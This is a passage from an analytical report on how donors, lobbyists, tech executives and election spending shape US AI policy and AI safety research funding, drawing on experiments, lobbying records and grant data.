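This was a year before ChatGPT's release, when a state legislator probably received few emails about AI and the parties had hardly begun to divide over it. *How new issues become polarized*, drawing on a survey of 129 state legislators, describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examines whether that will last. Climate change, a much older and more partisan issue, may be a better guide to how legislators would respond to such emails now. In *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers’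 attention to climate change*, Loria, Pugel and colleagues (2025) found that emails did attract policymakers' attention, but that common advocacy techniques didn't improve engagement.

### The same briefing from two messengers

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, measured whether legislators cosponsored a bill by publicly putting their names to it, an outcome closer to a vote. In his experiment, published in 2018, a staff member of a Southern state legislature's Veterans' Caucus briefed randomly chosen legislators on bills about veterans. The briefings raised the share who cosponsored a bill by about five percentage points, a large effect in a legislature where just under 10 per cent of members cosponsor a typical veterans' bill. The result is evidence that policy research can change what legislators are willing to support in public.

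The staffer was a trusted insider, but most people who want to influence a legislature are outsiders. The next year, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer added an outsider to the design. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) describes him as a disabled veteran who had once interned at the legislature and now campaigned for veterans there. He and the staffer gave the same information, face to face, to different legislators. Each legislator heard about four of 16 bills, again picked at random.

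Legislators cosponsored 16.3 per cent of the bills on which they had no briefing, 13.5 per cent of those on which the advocate briefed them, and 26.7 per cent of those on which the staffer did. Part of the staffer's lead arose because the random draw had given him a more favourable mix of bills. After allowing for this, Camp and colleagues found that the staffer's briefings raised support by four percentage points and that the advocate's had no detectable effect.

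They also ran three experiments in a Northern state with professional lobbyists for colleges and universities. The lobbyists sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. None of the experiments found an increase in supportive tweets, but hardly any legislators tweeted at all. In the first, there were about six supportive tweets from legislators who weren't sent the research and three from those who were. In the last, there were none from either group. With so few tweets, the experiments could have detected a large effect but could easily have missed a small one. In the first two, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent the research only to some, so those experiments tested the effect of the research, not of the lobbyist's attention.

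Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can change legislators' positions but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from lobbyists. Two experiments they summarise fit this fairly well. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee didn't win legislators' support, although calls from constituents may have done so. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying legislative staff raised their legislators' public support by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner, not when they talked in the capitol building.

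The comparison between the advocate and the staffer is still weak evidence for a general rule, because there was only one of each and one man may have explained the bills better. It also doesn't test Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, since that help needn't produce new cosponsors.

If the finding holds, legislators' wariness of lobbyists protects them less than it seems to, because a donor can also pay for people who work in legislators' offices. The fellow whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed with Senator Heinrich was in a position more like the staffer's than the advocate's. Legislators might discount a fellow's advice if they remembered who was paying, but the experiment didn't test this because its staffer had no such sponsor.

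### Scientists, journalists and celebrities

Experiments on the public can vary the messenger more easily. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports one with 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing. The others read a short text about either how AI can save energy and monitor the environment or how much electricity it uses. The text came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

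The control group's average was 8.5. The favourable text raised the rating by 20.5 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4, but the messenger made almost no difference:

| | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Opinions about policy moved less. The unfavourable text raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 5.4 points on a similar scale. The favourable text lowered it by 4.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The messenger mattered for only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and chance alone would produce about one such result in that many comparisons.

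The experiment doesn't show that people don't care who is speaking. It compared scientists with journalists, both professionals whose job is to inform, and didn't involve anyone rich or famous. The news version also reported scientists' findings, which weakened the contrast further because both versions had a scientist's authority behind them.

They also had arguments to read. In Moore's experiment with the black and white rectangles, the students had almost nothing to go on except their partner's answer and education, and the partner's status influenced them. People given an argument can judge it for themselves, at least to some extent. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) fits this explanation. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans read a persuasive message about a policy. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert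 did, and some were told nothing about the author. The label didn't change how much the message persuaded them, even though the researchers had picked policies on which people had weak opinions so that the label would be more likely to have an effect.

Famous people often supply only an endorsement, so evidence about endorsements is more relevant to them. Baxter-King (2025) analysed ten experiments, conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic with 85,191 survey respondents, that compared endorsements with guidance and with factual information. Some endorsements polarised people according to how their party felt about the endorser, some backfired with people in general, and others had no effect. Where information worked, it moved supporters of both parties in the same direction by similar amounts.

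If AI resembles COVID in this respect, an investor close to President Trump who endorses an AI bill might win over some Republicans but put off as many Democrats or more, so his net effect on public opinion could be zero or negative, however many people heard him. But opinions about COVID were unusually partisan, and many people may not yet connect AI rules with either party.

No published experiment seems to have compared a message about AI attributed to a celebrity or technology executive with the same message attributed to an unknown expert. Researchers could easily design one that randomly attributes support for a testing rule to a famous investor, an engineer who runs such tests, or nobody, and gives reasons for the rule to only half the respondents. This would show whether people consider the investor as reliable as the engineer, and whether they stop doing so when given reasons.

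Several technology leaders predict human-level AI within the decade. Menon and Zhang, whose study of such forecasts appears in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, found that telling people AI could soon take over jobs hardly made them more worried about losing their own. They didn't test how the forecaster's credibility affects this.

Even a clear effect in such a survey might not carry over to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which chatbots tried to change either their opinions or their actions, including signing real petitions and giving money to charity. The chatbots succeeded at both, but the experiments found no correlation between their effects on opinions and their effects on actions. Supplying information drove the changes of opinion, but there was no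 evidence that it drove the actions. The pattern may differ for human messengers such as celebrities. Still, a text that moves an average rating by 20 points might not lead anyone to write to Congress, and a film star might persuade many people to sign a petition without changing their opinions about AI.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of the donors who fund work on catastrophic risk often complain that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which Nature's editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords similarly warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such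 as cyber attacks and disinformation. The Lords also accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

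The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the rise in the third was no longer significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. These ratings should have fallen if concern about extinction came at the expense of present harms.

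One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, so they adjusted for the likelihood that some results would look significant by luck. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

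Missing by a thousandth is a poor reason to dismiss a result, but the third study asked the same question again and found a rise of 0.11. The reported probability for that rise implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a true fall of 0.4 unlikely among the people in that study. The second study differed somewhat, since half its participants were British and each person rated only one statement of each kind. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers and weaker evidence against a small one.

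People were also more worried about present harms to begin with. In the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to, whichever headlines they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found something similar. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. Two of the authors work at the Seismic Foundation and are themselves worried about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that result.

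These results don't show what happens in a newspaper, a legislature or a foundation, where space, time and money are limited. In the experiment, reading five headlines about extinction didn't mean missing five others about biased hiring software, but on a newspaper's front page, a story about one takes space from the other.

A survey respondent can rate both bias and extinction at nine out of ten, but an hour spent on one can't be spent on the other. In the earlier example, a legislator's office has 20 hours a week for AI. If her staff start spending five of those hours on extinction, they have 15 left for everything else, however much she worries about bias. But if the warnings persuade her to give AI 30 hours, ten of them for extinction, present harms keep their 20. Whether extinction crowds out present harms therefore depends on whether the total time for AI grows, and Hoes and Gilardi's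 participants didn't have to divide a total between the two.

Research budgets raise the same problem when the money could have gone to other work. A public agency with a fixed budget for AI research has to cut something to pay for work on extinction. But a donor who cares only about extinction would never have funded a study of hiring software, so the gift takes no money away from one. The gift could still draw away researchers who would otherwise have studied hiring software.

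The public's steady worry about present harms might not keep legislators focused on them either. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions have the most influence on policy. In their survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Legislators could therefore shift their attention from bias to extinction risk, or from both to economic growth, without many voters noticing.

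A version of the Schiffs' experiment could test directly whether warnings about extinction distract legislators from present harms. The emails would offer two webinars, one about extinction and one about present harms, and some would open with a warning about extinction. If that warning lowered registrations for the webinar on present harms, the critics would have evidence that it distracts the people they are worried about.

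## Public records of access and political spending

A billionaire's seat on a presidential council and a $60 million election campaign both leave public records, though nobody can run an experiment on either.

Of these records, a seat or a meeting is the weakest evidence of influence, because it shows only access. Witness lists and quotations in the news show a little more, since the person got to speak on the question. Spending figures show how hard someone tried. If an advocate's wording turns up in a regulation, officials probably read the advocate's letter. Researchers come closest to measuring influence when they compare many decisions with what different groups wanted, although a group can get its way for reasons unrelated to its efforts.

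### The President's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a panel of volunteers from outside the federal government who advise the White House. It has no formal decision-making power, according to R&D World. President Trump re-established it in January 2025 and took 14 months to name any members. Of the 13 he named, 12 are current or former technology executives or investors, according to Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. They include Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The other member is John Martinis, a university physicist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize.

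Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* compares the new council with the two before it, leaving out the chairs:

| Council | Members | Academic researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 13 | 7 |
| Biden | 28 | 19 |
| Trump, March 2026 | 13 | 1 |

Taylor counts the first term slightly differently, with eight university scientists among the 15 people who served. He also notes that industry members of earlier councils were usually heads of research or chief technology officers. Only two of the seven industry members in Trump's first term were chief executives.

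Under Biden, 20 of the council's 30 members belonged to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which elect people for distinguished work in those fields. At least three of the new council's 13 members also belong. National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Brin, Huang and Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD, as members of the engineering academy. The new council might be better informed than Biden's on a question about chip design.

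In October 2026 Trump's new AI task force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, asked the council for a report on the risks of AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will evaluate three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". In March the evolutionary biologist Vaughan Cooper had complained that the council didn't have a single biologist. Several members run companies that build AI models or sell the chips for them, so they know a good deal about how such companies work, but they would also bear much of the cost of any rule on accountability.

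The members may not write much of the report themselves. Subcommittees do most of the council's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare its reports. So a council of non-experts could produce an expert document, though members could still affect which risks it stresses and what it recommends.

If the report advises the government to leave most safety work to the companies, that would be weak evidence that the members had changed anything. The task force already intends to let industry take the lead in managing risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Kenny Evans, a specialist in science policy, told Nature in a report republished by Scientific American that a council's membership has historically reflected the president's own priorities. If a president picks advisers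 because they agree with him, their later agreement doesn't show that they influenced him. There would be much stronger evidence of influence if the council urged binding rules and the White House then dropped its opposition to them.

David Sacks has access through both bodies, as co-chair of the council and as an outside participant in the task force that commissioned the council's report. The task force has 120 days from mid-October, so it runs until mid-February 2027 unless it extends its work.

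The council could have up to 24 members, and the White House said in March that it would appoint more soon. In autumn 2026, the summary of the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) still mentioned only the first appointments, though the White House may have made others since.

A seat on the council can also bring very little influence. Shortly before Trump named the members, House Democrats sent a letter from Rep. Foushee's office asking what the council was doing. They pointed out that the administration's own review of its scientific work in 2025 didn't mention the council.

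### Guest lists, witnesses and quotations

On 29 September 2026 Trump held a lunch on AI at the White House. *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests at Trump's AI lunch* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 31 business leaders and government officials had accepted, including Huang, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Amodei had also dined privately with Trump two days before. The public knows about the guest list because the news site Axios obtained it. The list shows who planned to attend, but not what anyone asked for.

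That same day, executives of six companies promised at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Trump called the deal "morally binding".

Trump might have settled on something similar without the guests, because his administration already favoured letting the industry set its own guidelines. It is also unclear whether the guests got what they wanted, since Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both called for more government oversight in the weeks before. The companies may have led Trump to ask for audits, if he would otherwise have asked for nothing, or to ask for less, if he would otherwise have faced pressure to ask for more.

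Records of congressional hearings are more systematic. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) compiles data on 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 and their 755,540 witnesses, about ten per hearing. The mix of witnesses varied between committees and over time, and some kinds of witness gave more analytical testimony than others. A committee's choice of witnesses depended partly on its goals and its relations with the executive branch.

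This last finding limits what a witness list can show. A chairman who wants to attack a bill can invite witnesses who will attack it, in which case their testimony results from his opinion rather than causing it. The list is better evidence of who was not heard.

Ban and her colleagues' data end four years before the release of ChatGPT, so they miss most of Congress's hearings on AI. Even an up-to-date count of hearings would leave out some of the best-known events. In September 2023, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang went to the Senate to discuss AI at the first of Senator Chuck Schumer's "Insight Forums", which was a closed meeting rather than a hearing.

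Quotations in the news reach more people than testimony does, and researchers can count them. The best-known count for AI, now dated, is *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), for which Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute studied 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Almost 60 per cent of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and about 12 per cent mentioned Elon Musk. *Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) argued that Canada's established news media had kept AI from becoming a public controversy.

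Governments have since become much more involved, so their share of the sources has probably grown. The older pattern still shows how companies can set an agenda without persuading anyone. If most stories begin with a product launch, readers mostly hear about the questions that launches raise. But a count of mentions doesn't measure endorsement, because some of those articles about Musk will have made fun of him.

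### What lobbying totals include

American lobbyists must file quarterly reports on their income or spending and the issues they worked on. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* calculates from these reports that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record.

This total includes money spent on other issues, because firms don't have to divide their income by issue. If a client pays a firm $100,000 to lobby on tax, trade and AI, the whole $100,000 goes into the AI total. Bloomberg Government's search terms also included robotics, self-driving cars and smart glasses. But the total leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists, and it can't include advisers who never register. For example, the defence company TurbineOne works with the firm Forbes Tate on how to present its views on AI, but Forbes Tate isn't registered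 to lobby for TurbineOne, so those fees aren't counted.

Counting organisations instead of dollars has a similar problem. The number that lobbied on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023, according to data from the nonprofit OpenSecrets in TIME's *Big Tech Is Dominating the AI Lobbying Frenzy in Washington*. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, citing the Financial Times, gives more than 500 for the first half of 2025. Two congressional staffers told TIME that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that everyone now wanted to talk about AI. Much of the increase came from companies like Visa and the drug maker GSK, which began to mention AI in their lobbying reports.

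Figures for single companies are easier to interpret. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington in First Half* puts the spending of 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations at $41 million for the first half of 2026, 8 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta spent the most between April and June, nearly $6 million, and Alphabet spent $5.3 million. The AI specialists spend less, but their spending is growing faster. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each company's highest quarterly figure so far. Four years earlier, none of the three had federal lobbyists.

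Sources disagree even on these figures. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gave the three companies' total for that quarter as $7.5 million, while the sums above add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't obviously account for $1.7 million. Infobae puts Nvidia's 2025 spending at $6 million and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts it at $4.9 million, but both show a steep rise from $640,000 in 2024.

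A bigger problem is that companies can list a bill in these reports without revealing whether they support or oppose each part. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) warns of this, and also that spending doesn't show that any decision changed. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on AI safety standards, among other subjects, in the spring. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect its members' copyrights from AI companies, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. A total for "AI lobbying" includes both this money and spending by the AI companies on the other side.

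Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerates when he says that all the money is on the side of no regulation. It would be more accurate to say that the largest lobbying budgets belong to companies that AI rules would bind.

AI companies with big lobbying budgets have not always got what they wanted. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* reports that the industry tried and failed to get Congress to bar states from regulating AI. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, called this a resounding loss. But in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, she argues that lobbying led the government to prefer soft signals over enforceable rules. She may be right, but Trump has said repeatedly that regulation would hold America back against China, and a president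 who believes that would probably have favoured soft signals anyway.

General research on lobbying gives another reason not to infer influence from spending. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and colleagues followed a random sample of 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak relationship between a side's resources and its success. Rich organisations often lined up on both sides of the same issue. Existing policy also usually survived, and it already reflected past uses of power. The finding therefore suggests that the better-funded side of a new dispute can't count on winning it, but not that money is harmless.

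### The 2026 midterm elections

Both camps spent far more on the November 2026 elections than on lobbying. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and whose funders include Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules and whose backers include Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit reports that Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom 10 won, and Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won, with two races still undecided.

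Those are win rates of 59 and 85 per cent. Leading the Future spread its money widely and gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without the money, so its higher win rate doesn't mean that it had more effect.

An invented example shows how misleading win rates can be. Suppose a group backs 48 candidates. Forty are in safe seats and have a 95 per cent chance of winning without its help, and the other eight have an even chance. The group should expect 40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42 wins without spending anything, so 41 wins would be slightly worse than expected. Suppose another group backs 17 candidates, all with an even chance. It should expect 8.5 wins, so 10 would be slightly better than expected. The second group would have the better claim to have made a difference, despite its lower win rate.

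It wouldn't be a strong claim, though. Luck alone would typically raise or lower each group's total by about two wins. Even if analysts knew every candidate's chances exactly, they couldn't clearly tell from a group's win rate whether it had changed the result of one or two races.

The most expensive fight over AI in a single race was June's Democratic congressional primary in upper Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost, although Public First spent more. The result alone doesn't show whether Leading the Future's spending beat him or he was already losing.

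There is some reason to think the money mattered in this race. Kalla and Broockman, who ran the experiment on donors' access to Congress, later pooled 49 field experiments on campaigning. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't choose by party label. Money is therefore more likely to matter in a race like Bores's than in a November contest between a Republican and a Democrat.

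In South Carolina's Senate race, for example, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. The state is heavily Republican, and her loss was one of the surprises of the year, though the spending may have narrowed her defeat. An analyst who had counted the seat as safe would have been wrong, and estimates like the ones above could be wrong in the same way.

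Defeating Bores also hurt Leading the Future in ways that its win rate doesn't reflect. It mobilised supporters of AI safety. Brockman had given the group $25 million and was planning to give the same again, but he backed out after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he wouldn't give again. Yet other legislators who watched someone spend $8 million against the author of an AI law may now hesitate to write one. If so, Leading the Future's influence extends to bills that are never introduced.

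Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, doubts this. He expects members of Congress to be more frightened of voters than of the industry's money. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good.

Electing a candidate also does not necessarily change policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its top beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". The winners backed by Public First seem closer to its views. They include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote sweeping AI laws in California and Colorado, but both held those views before Public First supported them. If Public First's money had any effect, it helped allies win seats in Congress rather than changing their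 views, much as lobbyists in Hall and Deardorff's account affect how much their allies can do.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. To pass a bill, Public First's side needs those 60 senators, a majority in the House and a president who will sign it. Opponents such as Leading the Future can block a bill with 41 senators, or weaken it with enough allies on one committee. A few grateful legislators may therefore help Leading the Future more than ten committed ones help Public First.

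The two groups together spent about $117 million, less than the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC ($166 million) or Musk alone (more than $445 million). Musk has interests in AI, but the share of his spending that was about AI is unknown. The totals also don't identify donors who legally stay anonymous.

### Following the words

A researcher can trace advocates' influence on a decision more closely by comparing its text with what they wrote beforehand. This is simple when passages are copied. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared state bills with "model" bills that companies and campaign groups had drafted. They found that more than 10,000 bills introduced over eight years were almost entirely copied, and that more than 2,100 of these had become law.

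Most influence on wording is less blatant, so researchers also measure how similar two documents are overall. One common method treats each document as a list of word counts. Suppose a program counts only "burden", "testing" and "privacy". A company's letter uses them 3, 4 and 0 times, and a charity's letter uses them 6, 8 and 0 times. The program multiplies the matching counts and adds them up, then divides by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts:

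(3 × 6 + 4 × 8 + 0 × 0) ÷ (5 × 10) = 1.

A score of 1 means that the two letters use these words in the same proportions, even though the charity's letter is longer. If another group's letter uses the words 0, 3 and 4 times, its score against the company's letter is 12 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.48.

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman, Hackinen and Trebbi (2021) compared texts to study whether companies' donations win them allies among nonprofits. They combined records of corporate foundations' grants with the public comments that companies and nonprofits sent to American regulators between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same proposed rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the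 regulator's discussion of the final version was closer to the company's own comments.

This is the problem of the famous investor and the three organisations that repeat his view. A regulator who hears the same argument from a company and a charity will take it more seriously than if it came from the company alone, and often doesn't know that the company pays the charity. The timing makes it harder to argue that the two simply share long-standing interests.

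Companies may still be giving to groups that were about to comment anyway. A company that expects a rule might also look for charities that already agree with it and help them comment. The money would then enable a comment without changing anyone's opinion. The link to the final rule is weaker still. Regulators have to respond to significant comments, and an official who rejects an argument will use much the same words as one who accepts it. Similar text shows that the regulator paid attention, which is more than a meeting shows, but someone has to read the rule to find out whether the regulator accepted the argument.

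Researchers could apply the method to the more than 10,000 public comments that the White House received before it published its AI Action Plan in 2025. The comments came from companies and from nonprofits on every side of the debate. Combined with grant records, they could show whether groups with a common funder write similar comments, and whether the plan's language is closer to those comments than to comments from groups that don't share a funder.

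### Whether policy follows the preferences of the rich

The most ambitious method compares what people wanted with what the government did across hundreds of decisions, without looking at meetings, money or text.

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support for the change among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, measured where the major interest groups stood, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They then estimated how much each group's position mattered to the outcome, with the other two held constant.

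When support among well-off people rose from 0 (the least) to 1 (the most), the chance of adoption rose by 76 percentage points. The same increase in support raised the chance by 56 points for the interest groups and by 3 points for people on middle incomes, the latter indistinguishable from zero. A change that one in five well-off people supported had about an 18 per cent chance of adoption, and one that four in five supported had about a 45 per cent chance.

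Newspapers reported this as proof that America is an oligarchy. Other political scientists were less convinced, mainly because people on middle and high incomes usually want the same things (the correlation between their preferences was 0.78). When two groups nearly always agree, a statistical model can separate their influence only by using the few cases where they don't, and small errors in measuring their opinions can cause one group's influence to be attributed to the other. Bashir (2015) concluded from simulations in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that the model tended to greatly underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes. The model also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes.

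In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the rich and the middle-income group agreed on 1,594 of 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent, or about 98 wins to 87. If a coin toss had decided each question, a split at least that uneven would occur more than 40 per cent of the time.

Gilens had partly answered this in his earlier book, *Affluence and Influence* (2012). Many of those 185 disagreements are tiny, with perhaps 52 per cent of one group in favour and 48 per cent of the other. He found that, on questions where the groups differed by at least ten points, policy followed the preferences of the well-off and hardly responded to those of the middle. Enns (2015) objected that even on these questions the two groups often rank proposals in much the same order, so a government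 that followed either group would adopt similar policies.

The critics have shown that the 3-point figure is too fragile to support the claim that ordinary people have no influence, but they haven't shown that influence is equal. The study has a more basic limit as evidence about non-experts in AI policy. Its 90th percentile meant an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which describes people such as dentists and senior engineers. Nobody has polled enough billionaires on enough questions to measure their influence in the same way.

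People nevertheless often use an informal version of the method on AI. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* observes that recent policy matched the interests of the companies that spent the most. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump issued an order to limit them. Nvidia wanted to sell advanced chips to China, and the administration approved sales.

Two examples chosen because they match can't establish a pattern, and both have other explanations. Trump may have agreed with the companies from the start. Legislators may have their own reasons to be lenient with the industry. The Nation's *How Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* found that at least 106 members of Congress, or their spouses or dependent children, have investments in AI companies and their suppliers. At least 44 of the members who own AI shares sit on committees that handle matters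 such as AI safety and chip policy. This kind of comparison can't distinguish a member who votes to protect her own shares from one whom Nvidia persuaded.

Gilens and Page's data suggest another explanation: Congress seldom changes policy. Even changes that 80 per cent of the public supported happened only about 43 per cent of the time. Anyone who wants Congress to leave AI alone will therefore usually get their way, with or without lobbyists. But the industry failed to get Congress to bar state AI laws, which would have required Congress to act.

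## Grant records: who pays for AI safety research, and whether topics follow

Influence over research priorities should be easier to trace than influence over legislation, because a donor can pay for research directly, while money may not win the votes needed to pass a law in Congress. Grant records cover private donors fairly well and government programmes less well. They contain almost nothing about what AI companies spend on their own safety research, which may be a very large sum.

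### The donors in late 2026

The largest private donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of the field's funders, puts the organisation's giving at $409 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The 2025 figures differ because Manifund adds up two public grant lists, which leave out some grants, and one of the lists covers catastrophic risks in general.

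Moskovitz and Tuna probably don't choose most of the projects. Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI, and a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. But the donors chose the cause, and staff mostly look for grantees instead of waiting for applications. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm.

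The OpenAI Foundation may become the second-largest donor to AI safety research. It is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company whose risks some of its grantees will study. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models, defences against biological and cyber attacks, and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it hadn't published a list of recipients.

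Longview Philanthropy mostly advises other rich donors and directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025. Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF recommended $63 million in grants in its main 2026 round, with Tallinn paying $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, so applicants know what he favours before writing a proposal. Schmidt Sciences, funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025. More of its AI money goes to beneficial uses of AI and to making AI more capable.

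Governments pay for research too, sometimes together with private donors. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, two federal research agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control and robustness.

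Companies support safety research mostly by paying salaries and providing computing power for their own teams, and outsiders can't easily check the amounts. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

### How concentrated the funding is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of everyone in a market:

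H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

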